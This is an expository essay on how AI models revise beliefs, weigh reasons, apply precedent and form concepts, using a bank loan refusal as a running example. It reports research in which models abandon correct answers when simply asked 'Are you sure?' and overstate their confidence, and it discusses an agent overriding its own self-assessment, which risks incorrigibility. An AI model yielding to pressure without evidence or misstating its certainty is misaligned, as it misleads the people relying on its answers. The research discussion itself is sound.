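Suppose a model is 80% confident that the applicant will default, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. In 100 cases like this, the model would be right in 80, and the adviser would wrongly disagree in 30% of those, or 24. The model would be wrong in the other 20, and the adviser would rightly disagree in 70% of those, or 14. The adviser therefore disagrees in 38 cases, and the model is right in 24 of them. By Bayes' rule,

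(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63.

Because the adviser disagreed, the model's confidence should fall to about 63%, so it should keep its answer. On a two-way question, it should switch only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than its initial confidence. If the adviser had agreed, the model's confidence should have risen to about 90%. These figures assume that the model and the adviser make mistakes independently. They would not do so if both relied on the same faulty income record.

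### How language models revise in practice

Kumaran and colleagues compared models with this standard. A model first chose between two latitudes for a city. The researchers then told it that another model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%, agreed, disagreed or had given an answer that they did not reveal. They invented this other model, so they could set its accuracy and answers. They also either showed the first model its original answer or replaced it with "xx". The model could not otherwise recall that answer, as a person could, because it had only the text it was given.

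When its first answer was hidden from it, Gemma 3 12B gave far too much weight to disagreement. On average, disagreement lowered its confidence 2.58 times as much as it should have under Bayes' rule, while agreement raised it by about the right amount. A fall that large would lower the confidence of the model in the loan example from 80% to about 37%, so it would switch. In the experiment, when an adviser with 70% accuracy disagreed, Gemma usually switched unless its initial confidence was above about 96%. Gemma usually switched even when the adviser had 50% accuracy, no better than a coin toss on a two-way question, if its initial confidence was below 77%.

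Showing Gemma its first answer had the opposite effect. Gemma changed its answer in 13.1% of all trials when the first answer was visible and 32.5% when it was hidden. When the adviser disagreed, the rates were 39.2% with the answer visible and 85.0% with it hidden. Showing the answer also raised Gemma's confidence in it by about 21 percentage points, although the answer contained no new information. The effect disappeared when the researchers attributed the visible answer to a different model, so a visible answer alone was not enough to produce it.

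The two errors can partly cancel out. When Gemma saw its own answer and then received advice that disagreed with it, its final confidence was on average only about 9 points too high. But a bank could not rely on this, because the result would depend on whether the model's input included its earlier refusal. GPT-4o also showed both errors. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may weigh advice differently.

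A challenge can also change a model's answer without offering any evidence. In 2023, Laban and colleagues challenged ten models with questions such as "Are you sure?" The models changed their answers 46% of the time on average, and all of them became less accurate. Agolli also cites a 2024 study by Huang and colleagues, in which models that reviewed their own answers without outside feedback made correct answers wrong more often than they corrected wrong ones. An applicant could therefore get a refusal reversed by complaining, and the bank would be wrong to take the reversal as proof of open-mindedness. A model that revises properly should respond to evidence such as the employer's letter, but not to "Are you sure?" alone.

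Defeasible-inference tests check for this kind of discrimination by presenting a fact that supports a conclusion and then one that may undermine it. In 2024, Wilie and colleagues tested about 30 models with problems based on a psychological experiment. A model might read that a student will study late in the library if she has an essay to write, and that she has one. It should conclude that she will study late. If it then reads that she will study late if the library stays open, it should withdraw the conclusion, because the library might close. The models were generally poor at revising their conclusions when they should have. Those that were better at it often did worse on problems where the new information gave no reason to revise.

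### Wording and evidence

An applicant who receives a written refusal has to judge from its wording how settled the decision is. *Saying More Than They Know* (Bakhshi, 2026) compared 75 argumentative essays by language models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, with 75 by human experts and 75 by other people. Bakhshi distinguished genuine markers of uncertainty, such as "may" or a reference to particular evidence, from performed hesitancy, which sounds cautious but does not limit the claim. "This is a complex picture" would be performed hesitancy. "The debt figure may be out of date, because it is from March" is a genuine qualification that also shows the applicant what evidence could change the decision.

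The table gives the average number of markers per sentence, and the share of essays that left the question open at the end.

| | Experts | Other people | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine markers | 0.283 | 0.182 | 0.242 |
| Performed hesitancy | 0.057 | 0.058 | 0.114 |
| Essays with an open ending | 2.7% | 8.0% | 24.0% |

The models used empty caution, or "performed hesitancy", about twice as often as either group of people, and Bakhshi found no significant differences among the four models. Bakhshi also found that the models' essays combined this caution with more rhetorical flourish, and concludes that the models claim more than they have grounds for. The study does not establish this, because it measured style and did not check whether the claims were true or what evidence supported them. A language model labelled the essays, and the study did not formally compare its labels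 with human ones. The prompt also told the models to engage honestly with uncertainty, which probably increased their use of genuine markers of uncertainty.

Agolli cites more direct evidence from a 2024 study by Xiong and colleagues, which found that models tend to be overconfident when they state their confidence in words. A bank could check for this by recording the confidence stated in each letter and comparing it with how often later evidence overturned the decision.

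### Holding a conclusion while judging it unjustified

Doyle's system withdraws a conclusion as soon as it receives a defeater. Developers could similarly require an AI agent to abandon any conclusion it judges unjustified. Agolli calls this rule the veto and argues that it can make an agent worse at telling good reasoning from bad.

The argument concerns epistemic akrasia, the state of believing something while also believing that one's evidence does not justify it. In Agolli's example, an agent examines some software and correctly infers that an attacker could exploit it. A reliable evaluator warns that investigations like this one are usually flawed, but does not identify an error. The warning is an undercutting defeater, since it casts doubt on the reasoning without suggesting that the software is safe. Here it is also misleading. The part of the agent that assesses its reasoning accepts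 the warning, yet the agent continues to believe its conclusion.

Philosophers disagree about what such an agent should do. Some think the warning removes the justification for the belief, so the agent should give up the belief. Michael Titelbaum thinks the agent should instead reject the mistaken judgement about its reasoning. Others, including Maria Lasonen-Aarnio, allow that both the belief and the judgement may be justified. But Lasonen-Aarnio also offers what Agolli considers the best defence of the veto, which is that most warnings from a reliable evaluator are right and people generally cannot tell which ones are wrong, so they do better if they make a habit of giving way.

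Agolli replies that an artificial agent might be able to tell. Part of the agent may respond to an internal signal of sound reasoning that its self-assessment cannot use. Agolli imagines 1,000 conclusions that have received warnings, 900 based on defective reasoning and 100 on sound reasoning. The signal is present in 45 of the defective cases and 95 of the sound ones, and the agent keeps only the conclusions that have it. The self-assessment relies on a different cue, such as a rough check of the reasoning.

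| Signal | Cue | Sound | Defective | Agent | Self-assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | 38 | 1 | Keeps | Approves |
| Present | Absent | 57 | 44 | Keeps | Rejects |
| Absent | Present | 2 | 19 | Drops | Approves |
| Absent | Absent | 3 | 836 | Drops | Rejects |

If keeping a sound conclusion earns one point and keeping a defective one loses one, dropping all 1,000 conclusions scores 0 and keeping them all scores −800. Following the signal scores 95 − 45 = 50. The veto would also remove the 101 conclusions in the second row, reducing the score to 37. The self-assessment is right about 920 of the 1,000 conclusions, but wrong about 57 of the 101 that the veto would remove. Its overall reliability is therefore a poor guide to its reliability when it disagrees with the agent, much as a classifier's overall accuracy was a poor guide to its refusals.

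The self-assessment is still useful. Suppose checking a conclusion deducts 0.2 points and prevents the agent from reporting it if it is defective. Reporting the 101 disputed conclusions unchecked would earn 13 points, while checking them first would earn 36.8. Checking the 39 conclusions that passed the self-assessment would lose more points than it saved. Agolli therefore proposes that a negative self-assessment should prompt an investigation, and should force a withdrawal only if there is evidence that this improves the agent's ability to separate sound from defective reasoning.

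The disagreement alone doesn't show whether an agent should revise its conclusion or its self-assessment. Agolli contrasts the software case with one in which an agent concludes that someone paid an invoice twice because two ledger entries share a number, although numbers in that ledger are not unique. In its self-assessment, the agent correctly finds that the shared number doesn't justify the conclusion, so in this case it should drop the conclusion. Training an agent so that its conclusions and self-assessments always agree would not help, because it could learn to approve whatever it had already concluded.

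The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends on treating the two kinds of mistake as equally bad. If keeping a defective conclusion does more than about 1.3 times as much harm as keeping a sound one does good, the 44 defective conclusions outweigh the 57 sound ones, and the veto gives the better result. Also, no one has proved that any current agent fits the description. Agolli cites work by Orgad and colleagues in which a probe of one model's activations separated right answers from wrong ones with a score of 0.85, while asking the model scored 0.74 (guessing would score 0.5). This suggests that a model can contain information about its errors that is missing from its self-assessment. But a correct answer can come from bad reasoning, and Agolli acknowledges that no study has yet measured a signal of sound reasoning. Nor has anyone shown that such a signal guides which conclusions a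 model keeps after a credible warning while remaining unavailable to its self-assessment.

An agent that trusted itself over every warning would also be incorrigible, since it could dismiss each warning by citing the conclusion that the warning challenged. Agolli answers that developers must establish how reliable the signal is by comparing the agent's past choices with the facts.

The most useful part of the proposal for the bank is that believing something and acting on it can require different standards. Suppose the bank's agent concludes that the applicant would default but judges the income record too doubtful to support this. The agent could keep the conclusion as a working view while someone calls her employer. The call is a small burden compared with a wrongful refusal, so the bank should not send the letter until it has the answer.

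## Contextual knowledge and which reasons count

Once the bank has reached the applicant's employer, it will know what she earns, but it will still have to decide how much her income and debts should count in her case. People who say this "depends on the context" may mean that the same fact can be a reason in one case and not in another, that higher stakes call for stronger evidence, or that a good answer to "Why?" depends on who is asking.

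Philosophers call the first claim holism about reasons. Jonathan Dancy, its best-known defender, imagines someone who sees an object that looks red. Normally this is a reason to believe that it is red. But if he also believes he has taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, the same appearance is a reason to believe that it is blue. An undercutting defeater would only stop the appearance from counting, but here the appearance supports the opposite conclusion. Similarly, high debt usually counts against another loan, but it can count in favor of one if the applicant wants to replace expensive debts with cheaper ones, because she would owe no more than before and her payments would fall.

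Opponents of holism reply that a fuller description of the reason removes the variation. On their view, the reason against lending was something like "more debt than she could repay", which always counts against a loan, rather than "high debt". Either way, a bank that records only "high debt" needs a way to tell when that counts against a loan.

The second claim concerns how strong the evidence must be. If *p* is the probability of default, *G* the gain from a loan that the borrower repays and *L* the loss from a default, lending is worthwhile when

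*p* < *G* / (*G* + *L*).

If the bank gains £500 when a loan is repaid and loses £4,500 when the borrower defaults, it should refuse anyone whose chance of default is above 10%, including an applicant at 15%. If it also counts £1,000 of harm to an applicant it wrongly refuses, *G* rises to £1,500 and the limit rises to 25%. The bank should then lend to the applicant at 15%, although the evidence about her is the same.

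*Reasons, Values, Stakeholders* (Kasirzadeh 2021) applies a general form of this argument, known as inductive risk, to machine predictions. No evidence makes a prediction certain, so anyone who accepts one has to judge how bad each kind of mistake would be, and measures of accuracy cannot settle that. Courts make a similar judgement when they require stronger proof for a criminal conviction than for a civil claim. The bank's calculation requires only that high stakes affect what a person is justified in doing. Philosophers disagree about whether they also affect what she is justified in believing.

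### What the person asking needs

The third claim is about explanations. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (Besold and Uckelman, 2018) considers the question "Why is that car red?" Possible answers are that it reflects light of certain wavelengths, that someone painted it red, that its owner likes red, and that the dealer had no other colour left. All of these may be true, but a physics student and a friend of the owner would want different answers.

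Besold and Uckelman set three conditions for a reason to explain something to someone: it must be relevant to the purpose of her question, enable her to act in a more informed way, and be at least approximately true. "The algorithm outputted a 'no'" is true, but it usually fails to explain a refused loan because it gives the applicant nothing to act on. For AI systems, Besold and Uckelman add that users must feel that their search for an explanation is over.

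That last requirement is risky, because a fluent but false explanation can also satisfy people. Besold and Uckelman also require enough truth, but they do not say how much is enough. Their account also does not make justification depend on the audience. The applicant may want to know what she could change, a regulator whether the lending rule is lawful, and an engineer which input affected the score. The bank should answer them differently, but who is asking does not change how well the refusal is justified.

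Kasirzadeh argues that value judgements also affect which explanations people should accept. In the main example, a hiring algorithm rejects a candidate named Nora. Before the algorithm can process her application, someone must choose which of her features to record, how to measure them and which past candidates to compare her with. Kasirzadeh concludes that "because she is female" would not be a good explanation of her rejection, even if it were true. But it would be a good explanation of an indefensible decision, like the report that an applicant's age counted against a loan.

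Even with this correction, a refusal still has many causes, and someone has to choose which to mention. A bank that cites the applicant's debts presents the problem as hers to fix. If the bank instead cited the threshold it had set, which caused the refusal just as much, she might ask why it chose that one.

### When an earlier case binds

If the importance of a fact varies from case to case, a bank could seem free to weigh the facts however it likes. Lawyers face the same worry, and one answer is to require consistency with earlier decisions. This requires being able to identify what makes a situation comparable with others or distinct from them. Johnson, Karimi and colleagues call this ability context adaptability, and argue in their opinion article *Imagining and building wise machines* (2026) that current AI systems are weak at this kind of thinking.

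Two early programs made part of the skill explicit. HYPO compared trade secret disputes along dimensions that favoured one side or the other. Its successor, CATO, described each dispute with factors selected from a list of 26, such as "the plaintiff adopted security measures", which favours the plaintiff. One side cites a precedent, and the other distinguishes it by pointing to a difference between the cases. *Using Argumentation Schemes to Model Legal Reasoning* (2022) explains that the difference must weaken the citing side's case. The citing side can then downplay the difference by finding another factor that substitutes for a missing one or cancels an additional one.

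CATO's exchanges produce arguments on both sides but do not settle when a court has to follow a precedent. The philosopher John Horty has proposed a rule. In his model, as *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) defines it, a precedent consists of the facts of the case, the outcome, and a reason, which is a set of factors that all favour the winning side. If *W* is that reason and *L* is the set of all the factors that favoured the losing side, the decision establishes that

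*A* outranks *B* whenever *A* contains everything in *W*, and *B* contains nothing outside *L*.

A later court may decide however it likes, as long as its decision and the reason it gives do not reverse a ranking that earlier cases established.

Suppose the bank once lent to a man with a steady job and high debts, and gave his job as the reason. By doing so, it ranked a steady job above high debt. A second applicant also has a steady job and high debts, but recently defaulted on a loan. In the first case, the bank didn't weigh a steady job against high debt and a default together, so it can distinguish that case and refuse the second applicant. If it refuses because of the default, it ranks a recent default above a steady job and is bound by that ranking in later cases.

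| Applicant's factors | After the first case | After the second case |
|---|---|---|
| Steady job, high debt | Must approve | Must approve |
| Steady job, high debt, savings | Must approve | Must approve |
| Steady job, high debt, recent default | May do either | Must refuse |
| Steady job, recent default | May do either | Must refuse |
| Steady job, savings, recent default | May do either | May do either |

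The fourth row depends on the reason the bank gave. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) also describes a simpler model, in which the stated reason doesn't matter and a court is bound only if the new case is at least as strong for the side that won before. There is less reason to refuse an applicant without high debts than there was to refuse the man in the second case, so under that model the bank could still lend to her.

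Horty's rule can also permit an outcome but rule out a reason for it. The bank may refuse the second applicant because of his default, but not because of his debts alone, since that would rank high debt above a steady job and contradict the first case. If our original applicant also has a steady job, she could object to a letter that gives only her debts as the reason for refusing her, because that reason is inconsistent with the first case. The bank would have to cite her low income as well, assuming the first borrower's income was not also low. She might reply that a guarantor cancels out the low income, as CATO would allow. This may persuade the bank, but Horty's rule would not require the bank to lend.

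The model captures only part of holism, because a factor's importance can depend on the other factors present, but the factor always favours the same side. Debts that the new loan would pay off would therefore need a separate factor from other debts. Precedents can also conflict if earlier decisions were inconsistent. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* resolves such conflicts according to when each case was decided and by which court. A bank might similarly let head office overrule a branch. Consistency doesn't guarantee correct decisions, because a bank that made a bad decision in its first case would have to repeat it.

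### Circumstances the form leaves out

A trained classifier can also respond to combinations of facts. Program A, from the earlier comparison of two lending programs, counts high debt more heavily if the applicant's income is low. The weight it gives debt therefore depends on context, at least where its inputs describe that context.

The lending program can respond only to the figures it is given. Suppose the applicant's debts come from medical treatment that has now ended, and the form has no place to record this. She will get the same score as someone with the same figures whose debts are still growing. Smart and colleagues make this point about prisoners, who cannot offer extenuating circumstances to a program that calculates their risk of reoffending. They note that the program can take new kinds of information into account only if someone retrains it. To retrain its own program, the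 bank would need records of enough borrowers in the applicant's situation for the program to learn how that situation affects repayment.

Kasirzadeh describes a human decision that depended on such a circumstance. In 2019, a 96-year-old man appeared in court in Rhode Island for speeding in a school zone. He said he had been driving his 63-year-old son, who was handicapped and had cancer, to the doctor. The judge called him "a good man" and dismissed the case. Kasirzadeh doubts that a neural network could ever measure or learn what moved the judge.

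Language models weaken the part of this argument about input. A model can read the old man's explanation, or the applicant's letter about her treatment, without anyone having planned a field for it. But it also reads her name, her spelling and the tone of her letter, any of which might influence the decision. Human judges pose the same risk, since a less appealing driver with an equally good excuse might have had to pay the fine.

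### Changes that should matter and changes that should not

A model that responds to everything in a letter is no better than one that responds to nothing. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Changes Matter?*, therefore test legal models with two kinds of change to a case. Some should leave the decision alone, such as a different ethnicity for the defendant, a paraphrase of the facts or an irrelevant expert opinion. Others should alter it, such as a change from intentional to negligent conduct, or new facts that establish self-defence. If *f*(*x*) is the model's decision on case *x*, and *x′* is the altered case, the two basic scores are

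invariance = share of irrelevant changes for which *f*(*x′*) = *f*(*x*),

alignment = share of relevant changes for which *f*(*x′*) ≠ *f*(*x*).

Neither score means much alone. A model that refuses every loan has perfect invariance. Alignment counts any change of decision, so a model that should switch from theft to fraud gets credit even if it switches to arson. To catch such errors, the researchers also check whether the model chose the correct statute. They report that existing models systematically respond to irrelevant changes and often confuse related offences.

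Their remedy, LexGuard, translates statutes into formal conditions. Language models acting as prosecutor and defender extract facts from the case, and a separate program checks which conditions those facts satisfy. The program ignores irrelevant details because no condition mentions them, though they could still affect which facts the language models extract. Chen and colleagues report that LexGuard improves accuracy and consistency. But it has a version of the classifier's limitation, because it also ignores any other circumstance that no statute mentions. In criminal law this may be right, since judges are supposed to apply the statutes. But it would not help an applicant whose circumstances the bank had not anticipated in its rules.

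Irrelevant details also cause errors outside law. In 2024, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple added irrelevant remarks to school arithmetic problems, for example that five of the kiwis someone had picked were smaller than average. Some of the models they tested, which are now old, subtracted the five kiwis from the total, and accuracy fell by 65% in the worst case. These models treated the number as relevant, as numbers in arithmetic problems usually are.

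Wording can affect moral advice in a similar way. In 2025, Vanessa Cheung and colleagues asked models about moral dilemmas in two forms, so that answering "no" to each meant recommending opposite actions. Most of the models were biased towards answering "no", so their advice could reverse when only the wording of the question had changed. No moral reason can explain such a reversal, since the situation was the same both times.

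### Telling cases apart

Zhang, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, removed the influence of wording by giving models lists of CATO factors instead of stories. Each problem contained a current case and a precedent with four factors each. There were three tasks, with 253 problems in each:

1. List every difference that could make the precedent a poor comparison.
2. Decide whether one given difference can be emphasised, and whether it can be downplayed.
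3. List every significant difference, meaning one that can be emphasised and cannot be downplayed.

For the second and third tasks, the models also received a diagram that linked the factors to broader legal concerns. In lending, for example, a steady job and a pension might both support "reliable income". If the earlier borrower had a steady job and the new applicant has only a pension, the bank could downplay the difference, because the pension also supports reliable income. If the applicant has neither, the difference is significant.

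| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models | 100% | 65% to 92% | 11% to 34% |
| Qwen3 without reasoning | 100% | 30% | 0% |

The researchers describe the results on the third task as a collapse. Part of the drop comes from the scoring, which counted an answer as wrong if any item in it was wrong. The reasoning version of Qwen3 was right 79% of the time on the second task. If a problem contained four differences and the model judged each independently with that accuracy, it would get all four right about 38% of the time, close to the 34% it achieved. The same calculation for GPT-5, which scored 92% on the second task, gives about 72%. No model came near that on the third task, so GPT-5 must also have had difficulty combining the steps.

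GPT-OSS-120B wrongly treated the identical products in the current case as significant because it found nothing in the precedent that supported the same legal issue. It missed that the defendant in the precedent had used invasive techniques to get the information, which supported that issue. Anyone who relied on its answer would have distinguished the precedent on a ground that the other side could easily downplay.

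These are failures to follow stated rules about which differences matter. Misleading prose cannot have caused them, since there was none. Success on the first task is also weak evidence of legal understanding, because the task requires only comparing two lists. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

### Reading a factor or recognising its wording

To apply any of this to a letter, a model must first recognise the relevant factors in ordinary prose. In *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, Zhang and Ashley (2026) looked for all 26 CATO factors in the activations of three small models, the largest with 8 billion parameters. They used short passages written by a language model, each expressing a particular factor or none. For every factor and model, a simple probe scored a passage with the factor above one without it at least 99.8% of the time.

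This seems to show that the models represent legal concepts, but a program that only counted words and word pairs did almost as well. Passages about poor security, for example, often mentioned a shared drive "with no access controls". Zhang and Ashley acknowledge that this experiment does not show whether the probes detected the concept, the phrases that usually express it, or both.

They also searched for single features, which are directions in the activations that a second network had learned to pick out. The best feature for each factor worked well, but some factors shared the same feature. In the smallest model, the paper lists the same feature number for "the information could be learned by reverse-engineering" and "the defendant actually reverse-engineered it". The difference would matter a great deal to a court, since a defendant who could have worked out a secret may still have stolen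 it. Combinations of features may separate the two factors, but a single feature that responds to both seems to detect the topic more than the legal point. As with the earlier probes, detecting a factor does not prove that the model uses it.

In these tests, models sometimes follow explicit rules about relevance. On Zhang and colleagues' second task, they do better than random guessing, which would be right about a quarter of the time. But changes in wording and irrelevant details can also alter their answers, and when models appear to recognise a legal factor in prose, the factor's usual vocabulary may be enough to explain the result.

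The bank could distinguish between these possibilities for its own model by testing it on three versions of the applicant's letter. The first reads, "My debts come from hospital treatment, which has ended." The second gives the same facts in different words: "I owe a lot because I was ill, but I am well now and there will be no more bills." The third changes two words of the first: "My debts come from hospital treatment, which is continuing." A model that responds to the reason should treat the first two letters alike and be more cautious about the third. A model that responds to vocabulary will tend to group the first with the third, because they share nearly all their words. As with the near misses in the welfare experiments, whoever writes the test must already know which fact matters. The bank would also need many such sets, about different circumstances, since a model could pass this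 one just by having learned to treat "ended" as a favorable sign.

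## Constructed knowledge and learned concepts

A model that has merely learned to treat "ended" as a favourable word lacks a loan officer's understanding of what illness does to someone's finances. According to constructivism, a theory that the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget developed from his studies of children, nobody receives this kind of understanding ready-made. Armengol and Jakhelln explain in *Summary of Presentation by Prof. Murray on Piaget and Cognitive Development* that each person constructs even the basic categories of thought while growing up.

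Piaget's unit of knowledge is the schema, a pattern of action that a child can repeat in new situations. *The Construction of Reality in an AI* (Johnston, 2023), a review of programs based on Piaget's ideas, describes two ways schemas develop. In assimilation, the child fits a new experience into an existing schema, as when a baby who can grasp a rattle grasps a spoon. In accommodation, the experience does not fit, so the child changes the schema or builds a new one. For example, a baby who cannot grasp a beach ball with one hand learns to use two.

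The loan officer could learn in the same way. He begins by comparing debts with monthly income, which works for clerks and then for teachers. But several farmers who looked like bad risks by this measure repay in full after the harvest. He could dismiss them as exceptions, or he could reorganise his thinking and compare debts with a whole year's income. He would then also understand why the monthly figure worked for clerks, which someone who had memorised a special rule for farmers might not. But he could also construct a poor concept, such as that of a "bad street" after three defaults on the same street.

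### From received answers to defended judgements

Piaget's stages end in adolescence, and later researchers looked for stages in how older students and adults think about knowledge. William Perry interviewed Harvard undergraduates in the 1950s and 1960s. Mary Belenky and colleagues interviewed 135 women for a book published in 1986. Patricia King and Karen Kitchener asked people about questions with no agreed answer, such as whether chemical additives make food safer.

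| | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perry | Answers are right or wrong, and authorities know which | Everyone is entitled to an opinion | Some positions are better supported than others, and a person must commit to one |
| Belenky and colleagues | Knowledge comes from others | Knowledge is a private intuition, and later the product of a method | The knower constructs knowledge and takes part in what is known |
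| King and Kitchener | Beliefs need no defence beyond authority or direct observation | Evidence matters, but people choose it to suit themselves | A conclusion is the most reasonable one on current evidence, and may change |

In the early stages, people justify a belief by pointing to its source. A loan officer at this point would defend a refusal by citing the manual. In the late stages, people justify a conclusion by showing that it is better supported than the alternatives, taking into account the consequences of being wrong. The officer would then defend the manual's debt limit with repayment records, and admit that the limit suits clerks better than farmers.

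Critics doubt that people pass through such stages in all subjects at once. Chatzikyriakidou and colleagues contrast stage theories with a "resources" view, in which even novices have many separate ways of deciding that they know something and use different ones in different settings. A chemistry student may accept an atomic weight because it is in the periodic table but demand evidence for a claim about diet. Experts also sometimes reason like novices. On this view, it makes little sense to ask which stage a person has reached without naming a subject and a setting.

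The same caution applies to machines, which are also harder to assess. King and Kitchener assessed people by how they defended their opinions in interviews. A language model has been trained on many essays whose writers weigh evidence and concede uncertainty, so it could give a late-stage answer about food additives regardless of what produced its opinion. Researchers who want to know whether a machine constructs knowledge have to examine how it learns and what it can do with what it has learned.

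### A program that invents concepts

Gary Drescher built a program to do what Piaget thought infants do. Drescher (1987), in *A Mechanism for Early Piagetian Learning*, proposed the design, called the schema mechanism, and he developed it in a doctoral thesis at MIT, *Made-up minds* (1989). Each schema has three parts: a context, an action and a result. In an example from Johnston, the context is seeing the hand at position X, the action is moving the hand backward, and the result is seeing the hand at position Y. The program controls a simulated body and learns as follows:

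1. It starts with a few built-in actions and a set of items, such as "hand at X", that are either on or off.
2. It tries the actions and counts how often each item comes on after an action, compared with how often it comes on otherwise. If the action makes a difference, the program creates a schema with that item as the result.
3. If the result follows only sometimes, the program looks for other items that make it more reliable and adds them to the context.
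4. Some schemas stay unreliable whatever the context, but once they work they go on working for a while. The program then invents a new item, which stands for the unknown condition that makes the schema succeed.

The third step lets the program find results that are rare overall. Suppose that reaching forward leads to a touch 5% of the time, but 95% of the time when something is visible ahead. The program would add the visible object to the context, and the schema would become reliable.

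In the fourth step, reaching left might produce a touch several times in a row while the program is looking elsewhere. No existing item explains this, so the program creates one that amounts to "there is something to touch on the left". It can later learn that seeing an object on the left is another sign of the same condition. The item can stay on when the object is out of sight, so it represents something that persists unseen. Drescher emphasised that such an item is not a logical combination of the old ones, so the program can represent a state it previously could not describe.

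A lending program on this plan might find that payment reminders work on a borrower for weeks at a time, then stop working, with nothing in the file to explain the change. It would create an item for the hidden condition and might later find that the condition begins at harvest time. The item would represent something close to "has cash at the moment", even though the program had no field for that.

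In its simulated world, the program reproduced several early steps towards the idea of a lasting object, but it stopped well short of adult concepts. Johnston reports that the work concentrated on the first five sub-stages of Piaget's first stage, which covers the first two years of life. Drescher presumed that the same mechanism would also work for later stages, where children acquire symbols and logic, but this remained unproven.

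### The board behind the moves

Most trained networks, including the bank's classifier, learn from stored examples instead of by acting. They may still form concepts that nobody gave them. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) set two tests for whether a network represents something. Its activations must carry information about the thing, and the network must use that information, so that changing it changes the output in a way that makes sense.

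The best-known evidence comes from Othello, a game in which two players place discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip each other's discs. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves that did not mention a board. The researchers then trained 64 probes, one for each square, which predicted with high accuracy from the network's activations whether the square was black, white or empty. When they altered the activations to match a different board, the network predicted moves that were legal on that board.

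Simple linear probes, which only add up weighted activations, had done badly. Neel Nanda and colleagues explained why in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). The network sorted discs by whether they belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than by whether they were black or white. With these labels, linear probes were highly accurate by the fourth layer on 1,000 new games. The first researchers had not used this distinction in their labels, which is good evidence that they had not supplied it to the network.

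*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) repeated the investigation with seven families of language model, including Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and reports more direct evidence that they learn the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the usual account, in which the original network first updates its representation of the board and then uses it to predict legal moves.

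Other researchers think this account is too simple. Millière and Buckner report that closer study suggests the network relies on a "bag of heuristics", many local and sometimes conflicting rules that together produce a good prediction. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network uses the board when it learns a new task. They gave every board position a random label, 0 or 1, trained the network further on a small sample, and compared its answers on other games. If the network uses the board, it should give the same answer for two games that lead to the same position, and often different answers for games that lead to different positions.

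The researchers scored both tendencies from 0 to 1. For the type of network used in language models, training on Othello left the first score almost unchanged (0.703, compared with 0.708 for a network not trained on the game) and reduced the second from 0.843 to 0.624. In four other types of network, training raised the first score but lowered the second. The networks seemed to group positions by their legal next moves. Even when a network reconstructed the board incorrectly, its version often allowed exactly the same moves as the real one.

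These results are consistent with the earlier ones. Altering the activations showed that a network can use the board to choose moves, while Vafa and colleagues' test shows that it may not use the board for anything else. A model trained to predict the next entry in a bank statement could have the same limitation. It might group our applicant with everyone likely to buy groceries tomorrow, whether or not they can afford another loan.

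### Kepler's ellipses and Newton's force

Vafa and colleagues ran a second experiment on planets. Johannes Kepler could predict orbits because he had found that they are ellipses, but Isaac Newton explained them by a force,

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers trained a network with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999 (R² measures how much of the variation a prediction captures, and 1 is perfect).

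They then trained it further to predict forces and used a program to search for the formula that best matched its predictions. On five samples of solar systems, the search produced five different formulas, all of them nonsense. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not include distance. The search found Newton's law when the researchers applied it to a comparison model that had the true masses, positions and velocities.

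Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure partly to how the first network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word, so the network had to learn that neighbouring bins were close together. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. They also varied how many past positions the network could use. The table gives the R² of linear probes for the force and for the shape of the orbit.

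| Past positions available | Force | Shape of the orbit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The network learned something like Kepler's ellipses when it was given a long history, and something like Newton's force when it was given a short one. The long history gave better predictions, so anyone choosing by accuracy would have picked the network that represented force less well.

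Liu and colleagues' result is real evidence that a general-purpose network can form a physical concept, but the researchers did part of the constructing. For short time steps,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)².

A network given only the last two positions can hardly predict well without calculating the acceleration, which equals the force in this simulation. Liu and colleagues imposed this restriction because they knew that Newtonian mechanics needs only two positions. They acknowledge that a probe finds only what researchers already know to look for. A probe also cannot show whether the network would apply the force to a new problem, which Vafa and colleagues had tested.

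The bank's model could likewise predict missed payments from the pattern of past payments or from what the borrower earns and owes. Both might be accurate, but only the second gives the bank a basis for working out what would happen if our applicant cleared her debts.

### Neurons as reasons

A model can put some of its learned concepts into words, such as the "spider" in the J-space. *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* (Hornischer and Leitgeb, 2025) interprets individual neurons whether or not the model can name what they respond to. It treats each neuron, meaning a single number in the network's activations, as a reason that counts for or against a proposition with a certain strength.

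The method starts with a sample of cases and a prior probability b for each, usually the same for all. The neuron's activation in each case is x. To see how the neuron bears on a proposition A, such as "the borrower defaults", the method gives more probability to cases where the activation is high:

new probability of A = Σ (cases where A is true) eˣb / Σ (all cases) eˣb.

The strength of the reason is then

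strength = ½ ln (new odds of A / old odds of A),

where the odds of A are its probability divided by the probability that it is false. A positive strength counts for A and a negative one against it. Apart from the half, this is the logarithm of what statisticians call a Bayes factor, a standard measure of how strongly evidence supports a claim.

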